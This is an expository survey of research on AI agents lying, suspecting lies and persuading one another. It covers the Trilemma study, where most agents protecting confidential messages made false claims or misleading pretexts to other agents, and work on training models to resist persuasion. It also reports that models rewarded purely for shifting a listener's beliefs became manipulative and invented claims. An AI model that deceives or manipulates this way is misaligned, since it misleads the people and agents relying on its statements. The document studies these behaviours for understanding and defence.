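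Distrust also looks better in this experiment than it should, because the agents received only false testimony. A separate experiment in the same settlement shows the benefit of listening to a truthful witness. Saboteurs secretly damaged the mine, and a tribunal had to decide what had caused each collapse. With no physical evidence or witness, a tribunal that could consult the inhabitants' beliefs blamed an innocent party in 60 of 102 cases, while a tribunal without access to those beliefs left all 102 unexplained. When the researchers added a truthful eyewitness, the tribunal with access correctly named 16 saboteurs in 107 cases, and named no one wrongly on the basis of eyewitness testimony. The tribunal without access couldn't use the witness.

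### When an agent suspects a lie

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, studied suspicion in a more ordinary setting, a simulated company where personal AI agents divide up work on behalf of employees. Two employees, Alice and Carol, have each privately messaged a friend that they won't work with Bob, who has harassed them, but one of them has to work with him. Their agents have read these messages and been told to keep them private, while another agent keeps pressing them for reasons. Of the 135 agents from open models that tried to avoid Bob, 107 either made false claims or presented a true consideration as though it were the real reason.

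To find out whether agents noticed false claims, Taraz and colleagues had another language model read the agents' private reasoning and messages in 82 runs with stricter confidentiality instructions. It found 187 occasions, in 60 of the runs, when an agent suspected or concluded that another wasn't being truthful. The agents raised 62% of these suspicions publicly in the company's chat, mentioned 18% only to their own employee, and gave no visible sign of the other 20%.

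Agents were often suspicious of excuses that the speaker could easily have got around, such as a clash with a meeting that could be moved. They were also often suspicious of claims that the manager had decided something, when the manager had already refused to decide. About half of the suspicions concerned false accounts of what people had said or agreed earlier, which the agents could check in the chat. Only 32 concerned pretexts or selective accounts, even though more agents misled others with true statements (41%) than with false ones (28%). The categories don't match exactly, but this suggests that the agents were better at noticing a false claim they could check than a true one chosen to mislead. The model that read the records didn't check whether the suspicions were correct, so they don't measure how good the agents were at detecting lies.

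Some agents decided that it didn't matter whether a claim was sincere. One of Alice's agents wondered whether Carol's agent was "just playing chicken", concluded that the group faced the same problem either way, and politely repeated its own position. In another run, Alice's agent found Carol's excuse unconvincing and guessed that she might have the same private reason as Alice for avoiding Bob but be unable to say so. It offered to go to the manager with her instead of pressing her to take the job.

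### Training better listeners

*Beyond Skepticism* (2026) defines vigilance as a listener's ability to decide how much to change its beliefs based on a speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. Robinson and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Wu and others, which found that language models can do this very well in controlled tests but less well with realistic material such as online advertisements. The models seem to understand motives when a test makes them obvious, but to overlook them when they are part of a larger task.

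*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) sets out a format for training models to resist persuasion. The model sees a question and an argument for a wrong answer, and is trained to give the correct answer, name the persuasive tactic, say that the argument is rhetoric and not evidence, and keep its original answer. This may well protect a model that already knows the answer. But every argument in this format is misleading, so a model could do perfectly in training by never changing its mind. It might learn to dismiss an engineer's warning at the bridge as an appeal to fear.

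*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) describes a more balanced method, which trains a model on three kinds of examples, rewarding it for a correct answer before anyone has argued with it, for refuting a false argument, or for accepting a true one. One test measures how often the model abandons a correct answer after several rounds of false persuasion, and another measures how often it corrects a wrong answer after several rounds of true persuasion. Both are needed because a model that never changes its mind would do perfectly on the first test and score zero on the second, while one that always gives in would do the reverse.

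Even a listener with balanced training may meet speakers that have practised on similar listeners. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) rewarded language models for moving another model's opinion in a chosen direction, while the listening model stayed the same. A model with three billion parameters became about as persuasive as much larger ones, and its skill carried over to listeners it hadn't trained against. This transfer suggests that different language models share some weaknesses.

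Cheng and You base their work on the theory of Bayesian persuasion, in which the speaker commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and the listener knows the rule. Even a perfectly rational listener can lose out. Suppose a ferry owner sets a sign at a bridge to light up whenever the bridge is unsafe, and also on just under 16% of the days when it is safe. A traveller who sees the light should raise the estimated chance that the bridge is unsafe from 1% to just over 6%, and take another route. The ferry owner turns back almost one traveller in six, although the bridge is unsafe on only 1% of days.

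Speakers trained in this way may also invent claims, as well as choose what to reveal. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding models only for how far they shifted a listener's beliefs made them substantially more likely to misbehave, including by making things up. The reward was the same whether a good argument or an invention changed the belief. Giving the models explicit guidance on strategy, starting from a better-trained model and including good conduct in the reward made them both more honest and more persuasive. Developers can therefore reduce the problem, but a listener usually can't tell how a speaker was trained.
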